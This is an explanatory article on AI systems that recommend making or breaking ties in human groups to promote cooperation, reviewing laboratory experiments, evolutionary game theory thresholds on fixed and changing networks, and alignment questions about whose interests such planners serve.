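# AI systems that rewire human social networks to increase cooperation

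## What it means for an AI to rewire a human network

An AI system rewires a human network when it changes who interacts with whom in a group without changing who is in it. It mostly does this by suggesting that two people start or stop interacting, and people decide whether to follow the suggestion. Researchers have studied such systems mainly as a way to raise cooperation, which here means that people give something up so that others gain. Most of the direct evidence comes from small groups playing for money online. Social media platforms do something related on a much larger scale when they suggest friends.

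McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, placed groups of sixteen volunteers on a network, a map of who interacts with whom. In each round, every player chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player a small amount for every connection and gives each connected person a larger amount. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A program then receives the whole map and everyone's latest choices, and recommends which pairs should connect and which should separate. The players accept or reject these recommendations, the map changes, and another round begins. A game lasts fifteen rounds, but the players are not told the number because knowing when the game will end may change how they behave. The program does not hand out money or play the game itself, and can change only who interacts with whom.

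A tie is a link between two people who interact, and two people who share a tie are neighbours. In this game ties run both ways, so each neighbour's choice affects the other. A person's degree is the number of ties they have. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) used groups of sixteen people, which have 120 possible ties, and began with about 30% of them in place, or about 36 ties and a typical degree of four or five.

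A network is static if its ties stay fixed during play and dynamic if they change. Dynamic networks differ in how fast they change. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) analysed an experiment with a fixed version, a "viscous" version in which 10% of pairs came up for change after each round, and a "fluid" version in which 30% did. The computer picked a pair at random and told one of the two what the other had done in the last round. That person could then form a tie if there was none, or break the existing one, without the other's consent. Shirado and Christakis used the same procedure for 5% of pairs, or about six pairs a round.

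Ties can change, and people can choose their partners, without an AI. The AI picks which pairs come up for change, and does so for a purpose, whereas the basic procedure picks them at random.

### The game and its payoffs

Most of the experiments use the same game. A cooperator pays 0.05 per neighbour, and each neighbour receives 0.10. Shirado and Christakis used US dollars and gave each player one dollar to start with. In the experiment that Jordan and colleagues analysed, the amounts were 50 and 100 points. The benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), which is what each neighbour receives divided by what the cooperator pays per neighbour, is 2 in every case.

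Players choose once per round whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to all their neighbours. This rule gives ties much of their importance, since breaking a tie is the only way to treat one neighbour differently from the rest.

A player with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 from them whether or not the player cooperates. Cooperating costs the player 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which leaves 0.05 for the round. A player who defects keeps the full 0.30.

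More generally, let *k* be the player's degree, *n* the number of cooperating neighbours, *b* the benefit and *c* the cost. A cooperator earns *bn − ck* and a defector earns *bn*, so in a single round a player earns *ck* more by defecting, however many neighbours cooperate. But a player who defects to save 0.25 withholds 0.10 from each of five people, or 0.50 in all. If everyone had five neighbours, each person would earn 0.25 a round if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which the group does well when its members cooperate but each member has a reason to defect. The two-person version is the donation game, which *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* describes as an instance of the prisoner's dilemma.

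Repetition makes the choice less clear-cut. Neighbours who meet a defector in one round may defect or leave later, so the move that earns the most in a single round may not do so over fifteen.

The same prices also determine what a tie is worth to the two people who share it. The table shows how one tie affects each of them in one round, with their choices held constant.

| Who shares the tie | Effect on each person | Effect on the pair |
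|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | +0.05 each | +0.10 |
| A cooperator and a defector | −0.05 for the cooperator, +0.10 for the defector | +0.05 |
| Two defectors | 0 each | 0 |

The middle row matters most for rewiring. Breaking the tie would leave the cooperator better off and the defector worse off, and their combined earnings would fall by 0.05 a round. It can therefore raise the group's earnings only if it later leads someone to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. Experiments are needed to find out whether people respond that way.

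Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to have ties with cooperators, and of defectors to have ties with defectors. According to *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks*, cooperation can thrive if some mechanism produces positive assortment among cooperators, depending on the ratio of cost to benefit (*c/b*). In this game, a cooperator whose five neighbours all cooperate earns 0.25, while a defector with two cooperators among five neighbours earns 0.20. When both have the same number of neighbours, a cooperator earns more than a defector if the share of cooperators among the cooperator's neighbours exceeds the share among the defector's by more than *c/b*, which is one half here. This condition is demanding, but it means that changing who has ties with whom can reverse which strategy earns more, even when the costs and benefits stay the same.

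### Planners, network bots and link recommenders

Three kinds of system can do the rewiring, and they differ in what they have access to and in what they control.

A planner observes the whole network and can recommend making or breaking any tie in it. The program in the opening example is a planner that McKee and colleagues trained by trial and error on simulated players. Its position outside the group corresponds to what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls the "planner perspective", which aims to improve a population's social infrastructure or policies rather than help one individual cooperate with others. The rules of the game allow a planner to create almost any network if the players accept its recommendations. It can leave someone with no ties or connect everybody to everybody.

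A network bot is a member of the network. The bots of Shirado and Christakis make a choice in the game like anyone else, nearly always to cooperate. They also offer a human neighbour the option of making or breaking a tie with another person, and the neighbour can ignore the suggestion. Shirado and Christakis deliberately denied the bots the overview that a central authority might have, partly because they wanted to learn what a well-meaning human member of a group could achieve by the same means. Unlike a planner, a bot that cooperates also gives each neighbour 0.10 every round, so any effect it has might come from the gift rather than the suggestion. To separate the two, the experiment included control groups in which the bots cooperated but suggested nothing.

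A link recommender suggests people for a platform's users to befriend or follow. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a survey of research on recommendation, describes the basic case, in which sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn suggest familiar people for a lasting connection that the other person must confirm. In some experiments, by contrast, one person can form a tie alone. Like a planner, a link recommender can use data from across the network, but it normally proposes only ties to add and leaves users to drop ties themselves. It also lacks the planner's clear record of behaviour, because people on a social network don't make explicit choices to cooperate or not. The operator usually has a different goal for the feature, such as more activity on the site. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts recommender systems among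 the forces already rewiring how people interact, and of the three kinds of system, link recommenders are the only one in everyday use by the general public.

All three leave *b* and *c* unchanged, unlike a better-known family of AI systems that work on incentives. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes an AI agent that designed a rule for dividing a common fund among the players who had paid into it. In *The AI Economist* (2021), a simulated government learns economic policy, including taxes, while the simulated citizens learn to respond. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) sets up a similar planner, which uses incentives to maximise the total returns of a population. In the game's notation, such systems add a payment or a fine to *bn − ck*, or change *b* and *c* themselves. A rewiring system changes only *n* and *k*, so it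 needs no budget and no power to collect money.

The distinction is less clear to the defector. One who loses a tie to a cooperator loses 0.10 a round, and a fine of 0.10 would feel much the same. Shirado and Christakis describe cutting ties to defectors as a form of decentralised ostracism. But an authority imposes a tax under a rule that people can read, whereas a neighbour cuts the tie, possibly acting on a suggestion that the defector never learns about.

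### Why this is an alignment question

AI alignment usually means making an AI system act according to human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that this description doesn't specify whose values. He separates three sources of failure: the system's formal objective may not match the true goal, the people who rely on the system may be unable to check what it does, and the system may serve some people at the expense of others. A program that rewires a group is exposed to all three, and it is more exposed to the third than most AI systems are.

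*Governing AI Agents* (2025) criticises the familiar picture of alignment, with one person and one assistant, because it ignores the harm an AI agent may do to third parties. Rewiring always affects someone besides the person who receives the suggestion, because every tie joins two people. Suppose a program suggests that a cooperator drop a defector, and the cooperator agrees. Under rules that let one side break a tie, the cooperator gains 0.05 a round and the defector loses 0.10 without having had a say. If the defector then behaves differently, this also affects the defector's remaining neighbours, who may never have received a suggestion.

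The system's designers, rather than the people on the network, choose its objective, the quantity it is built or trained to maximise. McKee and colleagues may well have chosen sensibly when they trained their planner on a combination of the players' capital and the quality of its recommendations, but the players did not make that choice. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, treats recommending neighbours in a cooperation game as an alignment problem and distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused. The payoff from the game represents a user's own interest, the share of cooperators represents the good of society, and the number of ties that users rewire represents engagement, which a platform's operator would want. Breaking the tie between the cooperator and the defector adds one rewire and makes one user richer and another poorer, but it does not change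 the share of cooperators until the next round.

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system can go wrong by favouring any one of them too much, such as the user at society's expense or the developer at the user's. The scheme fits rewiring, except that it is hard to say whether the user is the player who receives a suggestion, the group as a whole, or the organisation that set the program running. It may be more useful to follow LaCroix, who distinguishes "shareholders", who build, deploy, profit from or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. He expects the most serious misalignment where these are different people. For example, someone whom a link recommender never suggests to anyone is affected by it but has no suggestion to reject.

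Players can reject any suggestion, which McKee and colleagues present as a protection of human autonomy. The protection is real, but it covers only one tie at a time. A player who accepts a sensible-looking suggestion does not agree to the overall pattern that the suggestions produce, which only the planner can see. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that using such systems raises further questions of consent and governance, including who should direct, steer and fund them. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) similarly ask who authorises the use of AI systems in organisations, whose interests the systems' decisions serve, and who can challenge those decisions.

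These questions are harder in some settings than in others. LaCroix expects alignment to be easier where the objective is narrow and few people have a stake in it, and harder as a system spreads to more contexts and more kinds of people. The sixteen-player game is close to the easy end. Money measures the outcome, and every player with at least one tie earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. A platform with millions of members has no fixed payoffs like these, and its members may want quite different things from their relationships.

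## Theory: which fixed networks favour cooperation

A system that changes ties needs some idea of which networks help cooperation. The most exact answers come from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread when more successful ones spread faster. For many networks, the theory gives a cooperation threshold, written (b/c)*, which is the benefit-to-cost ratio above which the network favours cooperation. The basic models keep every tie fixed, so they compare networks but leave out the process of changing one into another.

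### Copying a neighbour

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) models people playing the same kind of game as in the laboratory, but averages each person's earnings over their neighbours. If a share *q* of someone's neighbours cooperate, that person's payoff is *bq − c* if they cooperate and *bq* if they defect.

A person's payoff *f* affects whether their behaviour spreads through a weight of 1 + δ*f*, where δ is the strength of selection. The exact results hold for weak selection, meaning that δ is close to zero and payoffs have only a slight effect. For stronger selection, no efficient general method can exist if P and NP differ, as computer scientists conjecture. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (Meng and Masuda, 2022) gives another reason to assume weak selection, which is that the game is only one of many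 things that contribute to a person's success.

Behaviour changes through death-birth updating. In the biological version, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with their offspring. In the social version, a randomly chosen person gives up their current behaviour and copies one neighbour, with probability proportional to that neighbour's weight. The person's own earnings play no part.

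Meng and Masuda illustrate one such step with a person who has three neighbours: two cooperators who each earn *b*/2 − *c*, and a defector who earns 2*b*/3. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, which is the laboratory ratio, the cooperators earn nothing and the defector earns 1.33. If δ is 0.025, the person copies the defector with probability 34.1%, compared with 33.3% if payoffs made no difference.

These small biases add up over many steps, until everyone cooperates or everyone defects. The usual test starts with a single cooperator at a random place among defectors. If payoffs had no effect, that person's behaviour would take over a group of *N* people with probability 1/*N*, or 6.25% for sixteen people. A network favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that, though cooperation may still die out most of the time.

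The best-known result for this model is from Ohtsuki and colleagues' 2006 paper, *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*. On a large network where everyone has the same degree *k*, weak selection favours cooperation if *b/c > k*. If everyone has four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

The rule holds because cooperators form clusters. Someone who cooperates has usually copied a cooperating neighbour, and other neighbours may have copied them in turn, so cooperators tend to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. On a large network of this kind, their effective advantage is one extra cooperating neighbour. That neighbour provides a benefit of *b*, while cooperating with all *k* neighbours costs *ck*, so cooperation is favoured when *b > ck*. Extra ties raise the cost without increasing the advantage, so cooperation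 does better on sparse networks.

### Meeting times and the general formula

People in real networks rarely all have the same degree. Allen and colleagues found the threshold for any connected network by tracing behaviour back through the people who passed it on. If Ana copied Ben, who had earlier copied Cy, Ana's behaviour came from Cy. Under weak selection, people choose whom to copy almost at random, so tracing a behaviour back is like a random walk, a path that moves from each person to a randomly chosen neighbour.

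If we trace the behaviour of two people at once and their walks meet, both behaviours came from the same person. The average time until the walks meet is called the coalescence time. Allen and colleagues prove that it equals the expected time the two people spend behaving differently before the whole group settles on one behaviour. People whose walks meet quickly therefore tend to behave alike.

The formula uses the average of these times for the two ends of a random walk of one step (*t*₁), two steps (*t*₂) and three steps (*t*₃). A two-step walk can return to its starting point, in which case the time is zero.

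The two-step average matters because people two steps apart compete to be copied by the neighbour they share. Suppose Ana and Cy are both neighbours of Ben, and Ben is about to copy someone. Ana's behaviour spreads to him only if he picks her over Cy, who is two steps away from her.

Suppose Ana cooperates. She pays *c* all the time, while Cy pays it only when Cy cooperates too. Over the whole process, Ana's extra cost is *c* × *t*₂, because *t*₂ is how long people two steps apart behave differently. On the other side, Ana gains when her neighbours cooperate, and Cy gains when Cy's neighbours do. Cy's neighbours are at the end of a three-step walk from Ana, so they match her behaviour for less time than her own neighbours if *t*₃ is larger than *t*₁. Her extra benefit is *b* × (*t*₃ − *t*₁). Cooperation wins if the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost, which gives

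(b/c)* = *t*₂ / (*t*₃ − *t*₁).

If *t*₃ is no larger than *t*₁, no benefit is large enough for the network to favour cooperation. Finding the meeting times means solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair of people. For sixteen people, that is 120 equations, which a computer can solve easily.

When everyone has the same degree, the equations have a short solution: *t*₁ = *N* − 1, *t*₂ = *N* − 2 and *t*₃ = *N* + *N/k* − 3. For sixteen people with four ties each, the three times are 15, 14 and 17, so the threshold is 14 / (17 − 15) = 7. In general,

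(b/c)* = (*N* − 2) / (*N/k* − 2).

In a very large population this comes to *k*, the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues. In a small group the threshold is higher.

| Ties per person | Threshold for 16 people | Threshold in a very large population |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 5 |
| 6 | 21 | 6 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 |
| 8 | None (infinite) | 8 |
| 15 (everyone tied to everyone) | None (−15) | Not applicable |

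The negative value for the complete network means that no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. When everyone is tied to everyone, defectors have one more cooperating neighbour than cooperators do, because cooperators can't benefit from their own cooperation. Defectors also give up less. A negative threshold also means that the network can favour spite, which in these models means reducing one's own payoff to harm others.

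The laboratory game has a *b/c* of 2, so the model favours defection on every network in the table. It would do so in a larger group too, because even on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the threshold falls towards 2 as the group grows but never reaches it.

But the bias against cooperation is modest. With δ at 0.025, *c* at 1 and four ties per person, Allen and colleagues' formula gives a lone cooperator's behaviour about a 5.5% chance of spreading to everyone in a group of sixteen when *b/c* is 2, and about a 6.7% chance when *b/c* is 10, well above the threshold.

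The table is only an approximation for the experiments, whose networks are random and give some players more ties than others. Shirado and Christakis started with an average of about 4.5 ties per player, which would put the threshold at 9 if everyone had exactly that many. The true figure is probably higher, because uneven networks usually have higher thresholds than even ones with the same average number of ties (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*). The experiments also pay players their total earnings, while the model averages earnings over neighbours. This difference matters only when some players have more ties than others.

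Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 people. About 71% could support cooperation at some benefit-to-cost ratio, and all of those had thresholds above their average degree. Thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average degree. Even two six-person networks with identical lists of degrees can have different thresholds, so the threshold also depends on who is tied to whom.

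### Adding and removing single ties

In a star network, one person (the hub) is tied to everyone else, and the others (the leaves) are tied only to the hub. A star has very few ties, but it never supports cooperation in this model. When a leaf updates, it can only copy the hub. When the hub updates, it chooses among the leaves, which have all received the same from the hub. Leaves that cooperate also bear the cost of cooperating, so they always have lower payoffs than those that don't. In the formula, *t*₃ equals *t*₁, so the threshold is infinite.

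A single tie between the hubs of two large stars changes this, lowering the threshold to 5/2. Leaves copy their hub, so a cooperating hub tends to end up with cooperating leaves and earn well. In a lone star those earnings make no difference, because the leaves have nobody else to copy. A second hub, however, can compare the first hub's earnings with those of its own leaves and copy the first hub. Allen and colleagues call such changes "graph surgery". For sixteen people in two stars of eight, their exact formula gives a threshold of about 2.75, which is far below the 7 for an even network with four ties each but still above the laboratory ratio.

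Extra ties between leaves can also make a star favour cooperation. Joining the leaves in pairs gives a shape that Allen and colleagues call a ceiling fan, which has a threshold of 8 when there are many leaves. For a hub with fourteen leaves, the seven extra ties lower the threshold from infinity to about 11.8.

These cases are unusual. Meng and Masuda changed one tie at a time in a range of artificial and real networks, and found that removing a tie usually lowers the threshold. In an artificial network of 100 people with a few highly connected members, every removal lowered it and every addition raised it. In another artificial network, made of two loosely connected communities, only one of the 306 possible removals raised it. Adding a tie had less consistent effects in some networks. In a network of associations among 62 dolphins, many additions raised the threshold and many lowered it.

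Meng and Masuda also tested a shortcut for predicting these effects. They calculated what would happen if a tie became very slightly stronger or weaker, and used the result to rank full additions and removals. The ranking worked well for removals in all nine networks they tested, but for additions the predicted and actual changes had a clear positive correlation in only three. Meng and Masuda do not know why additions and removals differ.

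A planner could use an even simpler rule for removing ties. Meng and Masuda lowered the threshold by repeatedly cutting the tie whose two ends had the most ties in total, and their own method did only 1% to 5% better over five cuts. Adding ties, which is what link recommenders mostly do, is harder. If this model described their users well, an arbitrary suggestion would be more likely to hinder cooperation than to help it.

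A lower threshold does not necessarily make people better off. Cutting ties makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it also leaves each person with fewer partners to gain from. With the laboratory payoffs, if everyone cooperates, each person earns 0.10 a round on a ring, where they have two ties, and 0.25 with five ties.

New ties look more promising where they connect separate groups. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, studied cliques, groups in which everyone is tied to everyone. A clique on its own never favours cooperation. Two cliques of *n* people joined by a single tie have a positive threshold, so cooperation is possible in principle, but the threshold grows roughly as *n*². For two groups of eight it is about 64, which is too high to reach in practice.

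The way the groups connect greatly affects the threshold. If two intermediaries form a chain between the cliques, the threshold grows roughly as 4*n*. For cliques of 100 people, the chain reduces the threshold from about 10,000 to about 400. Stars do much better than cliques because their thresholds approach a fixed value as the stars grow. When the hubs of many large stars are joined in a ring, the threshold approaches 3/2, below the average degree of about 2.

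Fotouhi and colleagues found the same pattern in less tidy networks. They started with four random groups. Three could not support cooperation at all, and the fourth had a threshold of about 43. When they joined each pair of people from different groups with a probability of 1%, the combined network had a threshold of about 14. They also divided four real friendship networks, from schools and a karate club, into communities, and found that each whole network was better for cooperation than its separate parts.

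A few bridges between groups help cooperation because they let whole groups compete. Defectors always do better than the cooperators in the same clique, but a clique of cooperators does better than a clique of defectors, and a bridge lets that difference influence someone's choice. With too many bridges, the groups merge into one dense network and the advantage disappears. This gives a planner a reason not to cut a group off completely, even when its members currently defect.

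### Stronger ties and larger groups

The calculations so far treat all ties as equally strong. If strengths differ, two people with a strong tie interact more often and are more likely to copy each other. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) describes the result using an "effective degree", the number of neighbours a person has after adjusting for tie strength. Someone with five ties who spends nearly all their time with one partner has an effective degree close to one.

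Strong partnerships can bring the threshold below the laboratory ratio. Suppose sixteen people have five ties each, and one of the five is twenty times as strong as the others. Under the 2016 formula for such networks, the threshold falls from 11.7 to about 1.5. The laboratory game has no such strong ties, because every tie carries the same payment.

Wang and colleagues looked for a rule that would work on uneven networks, and made each tie's strength inversely proportional to the product of the degrees at its two ends. A tie between two people with two neighbours each is 25 times as strong as a tie between two people with ten. In a network of 34 karate club members, this halved the estimated threshold, from 7.35 to 3.68. Among about 30,000 artificial networks, the share that could support cooperation rose from 79% to 87%, and the estimated threshold fell in all 13 real networks they examined.

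Under this rule, uneven networks could favour cooperation more than even ones, the reverse of the usual result. This suggests that a system could increase cooperation by encouraging people with few ties to spend more time together, without creating or cutting any ties. The calculations assume that tie strengths stay fixed and use an approximation that agrees closely with the exact formula except in very small networks.

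Many social dilemmas involve a whole group. In a public goods game, people choose whether to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor *r* and split equally among everyone in the group. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, gave each person on a network a pot to share with their neighbours, so that everyone takes part in their own game and in each neighbour's. They derived the value of *r* above which a network favours contributing.

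Networks look far more favourable to cooperation in public goods games than in pairwise games. Wang and Su checked all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight people and found that all but the complete networks, one for each size, support cooperation at some value of *r*. In the pairwise game with death-birth updating, more than half of the networks fail to support cooperation. Even the star supports contributions to public goods when *r* is above 4.

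Much of the difference comes from the game itself. A contributor to a pot shared by *G* people gets back *r/G* of the contribution, whereas a cooperator in the pairwise game gets nothing back directly. On a star, each leaf shares its own pot only with the hub. If *r* is 4, the leaf gets back twice what it contributes to that pot, which is enough to cover its contribution to the hub's pot as well. Above the threshold, a leaf therefore gains by contributing regardless of what anyone else does, and no longer faces a dilemma. Wang and Su acknowledge that contributing can become individually profitable, but point out that the network still matters because people in the model copy others instead of working out what would be profitable. We can infer little from this result about the laboratory game, in which everything a cooperator pays goes to other people.

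### What the assumptions leave out

The pairwise results depend heavily on how people copy. Under birth-death updating, the model picks someone, favouring high earners, and a random neighbour copies their behaviour. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that when everyone has the same number of neighbours, this rule never favours cooperation under weak selection, however the cooperators are arranged at the start. Under another rule, each person compares their own earnings with those of one random neighbour. Wang and Su found that none of their 12,111 networks supported pairwise cooperation under either rule.

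The reason is again that, under both of these rules, cooperators compete with their direct neighbours, the same people who benefit from their cooperation. Death-birth updating avoids this by having people ignore their own earnings when they decide what to do. This is a strange assumption about people playing for money, and every favourable threshold for the pairwise game depends on it.

Weak selection may also be a poor assumption for laboratory experiments. Allen and colleagues found in simulations that their formula stays accurate when cooperating reduces a person's weight by 2.5%, but money may influence choices much more than that in an experiment. Stronger selection can also change the direction of an effect. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* cites earlier work in which uneven networks greatly helped cooperation under strong selection.

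People in the model also have no foresight. In a public goods game on a complete network, contributing becomes profitable for each individual once *r* exceeds the number of people, so a person who worked out their own payoffs would contribute. The model still favours defection, because defectors earn more than the contributors around them and people copy whoever earns more. Foresight can also make cooperation worthwhile in a repeated game such as the laboratory one.

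Wang and Su say they leave out other influences, including memory, social norms, punishment and reward. They note, however, that a human experiment on fixed networks by Rand and colleagues broadly matched the predicted thresholds. Fotouhi and colleagues point out that everyone in their model plays with every neighbour, so nobody can exclude anyone. Under the theory, a *b/c* of 2 favours defection on the even networks closest to those in the laboratory, so lasting cooperation there would need another explanation, such as players rewarding past cooperation or leaving neighbours who defect.

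## Theory: networks whose ties change

On a fixed network, a cooperator with a defecting neighbour can only tolerate the defector or start defecting too. If people can also cut ties, cooperation can win at the benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 used in laboratory experiments, even when everyone has far more ties than would allow cooperation to win on a fixed network.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts showed this in 2006 with the simulations in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*. They started with 1,000 simulated people, half of them cooperators, who had 30 ties each. At each step, either a random person compares total earnings with a neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy, or two people with a tie reconsider it. Everyone, including defectors, prefers ties to cooperators, so two cooperators keep their tie. In a mixed pair, the cooperator wants to end the tie and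 the defector wants to keep it, and whoever earns more is more likely to get their way. If the cooperator does, they replace the tie with one to a random neighbour of the defector. When both are defectors, one of them replaces the tie in the same way. The total number of ties never changes.

The outcome depends on *W*, the number of tie updates for each update of behaviour. When *b/c* is 2, defectors take over if ties never change, but cooperators take over once *W* passes about 4. The rule for fixed networks, *b/c > k*, would require a ratio above 30. The critical *W* rises with the number of ties because people have more bad ties to replace. It falls when payoffs have less influence on behaviour.

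When *W* is 4, about 4,000 tie updates take place in the time it takes 1,000 people to reconsider their behaviour once each. That is about 27% of the 15,000 ties, roughly comparable to the 30% of pairs per round in the "fluid" laboratory experiment that Jordan and colleagues analysed.

Cooperation succeeds here even though people decide whether to copy a neighbour by comparing their own earnings with the neighbour's. Under that kind of copying, cooperation failed on every fixed network Wang and Su checked. But half the group cooperates at the start here, which makes this a much easier test than starting with a single cooperator.

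### How changing ties changes the game

A second model from 2006 explains why leaving partners helps cooperation. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak assume that ties form and break much faster than people change their behaviour, so each pair is connected for a steady share of the time, φ. If a missing tie forms at rate *a* and lasts for an average time τ, then φ = *a*τ / (1 + *a*τ). Multiplying each payoff by the pair's φ gives the average payoff, and behaviour spreads as if everyone played everyone else for these average payoffs.

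Suppose *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, ties between cooperators are active 90% of the time, and ties between a cooperator and a defector are active 20% of the time.

| | Earns from a cooperator | Earns from a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator | 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 |
| A defector | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0 |

If every tie were always active, a defector would earn 2 when facing a cooperator, while another cooperator would earn 1. With these tie lifetimes, the defector earns 0.4 and the cooperator earns 0.9. Defecting is still better when facing defectors, so the dilemma has become a coordination game, in which the best choice is to do what most others do.

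If a share *x* of people cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.9*x* − 0.2(1 − *x*) per potential partner and a defector earns 0.4*x*. The two are equal when *x* is 2/7, or about 29%. Above that share cooperators earn more and others copy them, while below it cooperation dies out. More generally, writing φ<sub>CC</sub> for ties between cooperators and φ<sub>CD</sub> for mixed ties, the share needed is

*x*\* = *c*φ<sub>CD</sub> / [(*b* − *c*)(φ<sub>CC</sub> − φ<sub>CD</sub>)].

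A planner can therefore help cooperation by controlling how long ties last. In the next table, ties between cooperators are active 90% of the time, while ties between a cooperator and a defector are active for varying shares of the time.

| Time that mixed ties are active | Share of cooperators needed when *b/c* is 2 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 80% |
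| 45% or more | No share is enough |

Here, shortening the bad ties lowers the share needed more than lengthening the good ones does. Even if ties between cooperators were always active, the share would fall only from 29% to 25%.

Pacheco and colleagues simulated 100 people with a ratio of 2 and mixed ties that lasted an eighth as long as ties between cooperators. The share of cooperators needed was about 35%. When half the people started as cooperators, cooperation almost always won if ties changed quickly, and had no chance if everyone stayed tied to everyone. The results differed clearly from both extremes only over about a tenfold range of relative speeds, so the formula still works when ties change much more slowly than it assumes.

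Cooperators in this model earn more partly because they have more ties. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, removed that advantage by averaging each person's payoff over their neighbours, and cooperation still evolved.

However, fast rewiring has to distinguish sharply between cooperators and defectors. In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) let people cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and the strength of each tie adjusts instantly to the average cooperation of the two people it connects. A tie between a full cooperator and a full defector is then half as strong as one between two full cooperators. With those strengths, the formula above gives a required share of cooperators of *c*/(*b* − *c*), which is the whole population when *b/c* is 2 and half of it when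 *b/c* is 3. The same share is the lower limit in their proof that, in a population of full cooperators and full defectors, average cooperation cannot fall if *b* is at least 3*c* and the initial share of cooperators is between *c*/(*b* − *c*) and 1 − *c*/(*b* − *c*).

### When ties form too easily

How quickly new ties form also matters. If all ties form at the same rate in the worked example, those between cooperators must last 36 times as long as mixed ones. If a link recommender then made every tie form four times as quickly, and people left defectors as promptly as before, ties between cooperators would be active 97% of the time and mixed ties 50%. A defector would earn 1.00 from a cooperator, more than the 0.97 another cooperator would earn, so the dilemma would return. In this model, suggesting more ties to everyone can cancel the benefit of people leaving defectors.

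People's own habits can also undermine cooperation. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* simulates networks in which the tendency to form ties with random people evolves alongside cooperation. Once most people cooperate, almost any new tie is beneficial, so those who form ties indiscriminately do best and their habit spreads. Defectors then find partners easily and cooperation collapses. *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (2026) describes a similar cycle in a model of group interactions. Under some model settings, cooperation grows, the network becomes denser, cooperation falls, the network thins out, and cooperation recovers.

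The speed at which individuals drop ties can also evolve. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) found that competition between cooperators and defectors leads to an arms race in how quickly each adjusts its ties. If human groups behave at all like these models, a planner would have to keep intervening to keep ties selective after cooperation had become common, when each person has the least reason to be selective.

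### Rewiring that ignores behaviour

Ties also change for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as the seasons or work shifts. In a model with death-birth copying and weak selection, *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) shows that these changes can help cooperators. This is surprising because one might expect the changes to hurt cooperators by breaking up their clusters.

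The main example is a network with two halves, a star and a clique, joined by a single tie. The halves occasionally swap shapes, regardless of how people behave. Without swaps, such a network with 17 or more people favours defection at every benefit-to-cost ratio (*b/c*). If the halves swap after each person has updated their strategy about once, a large network favours cooperation when *b/c* exceeds about 7.

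Swaps help because cooperation spreads through a star with a cooperating hub faster than it dies out in a clique. On a fixed network, cooperators take over the star but spread no further, because defectors in the clique exploit the one cooperator who could carry the behaviour across. After a swap, the old clique becomes a star, and the few cooperators left there multiply. Cooperators in the old star start to decline, but more slowly than the others increase. If swaps are very rare, one behaviour takes over before the next swap and the benefit disappears.

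In a network of 1,200 people with several stars and cliques, switching lowered the threshold from about 188 to about 3.5. This benefit depends on having communities that differ in density. Switching between two random networks without communities hinders cooperation, and hinders it more if one network is much denser than the other.

In principle, then, a planner could help without monitoring who cooperates, but it would have to change many ties. For 40 people in two equal halves, each swap means removing 171 ties and adding 171 others, and people who can reject suggestions would have to accept nearly all of them. Even the threshold of 3.5 is well above the laboratory ratio.

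### Agents that learn whom to leave

The models described so far give people fixed rules for changing ties, or no rules at all. Other simulations use reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error what earns the most. These agents also change ties, and the simulations can show whether cooperation and the habit of leaving defectors arise together.

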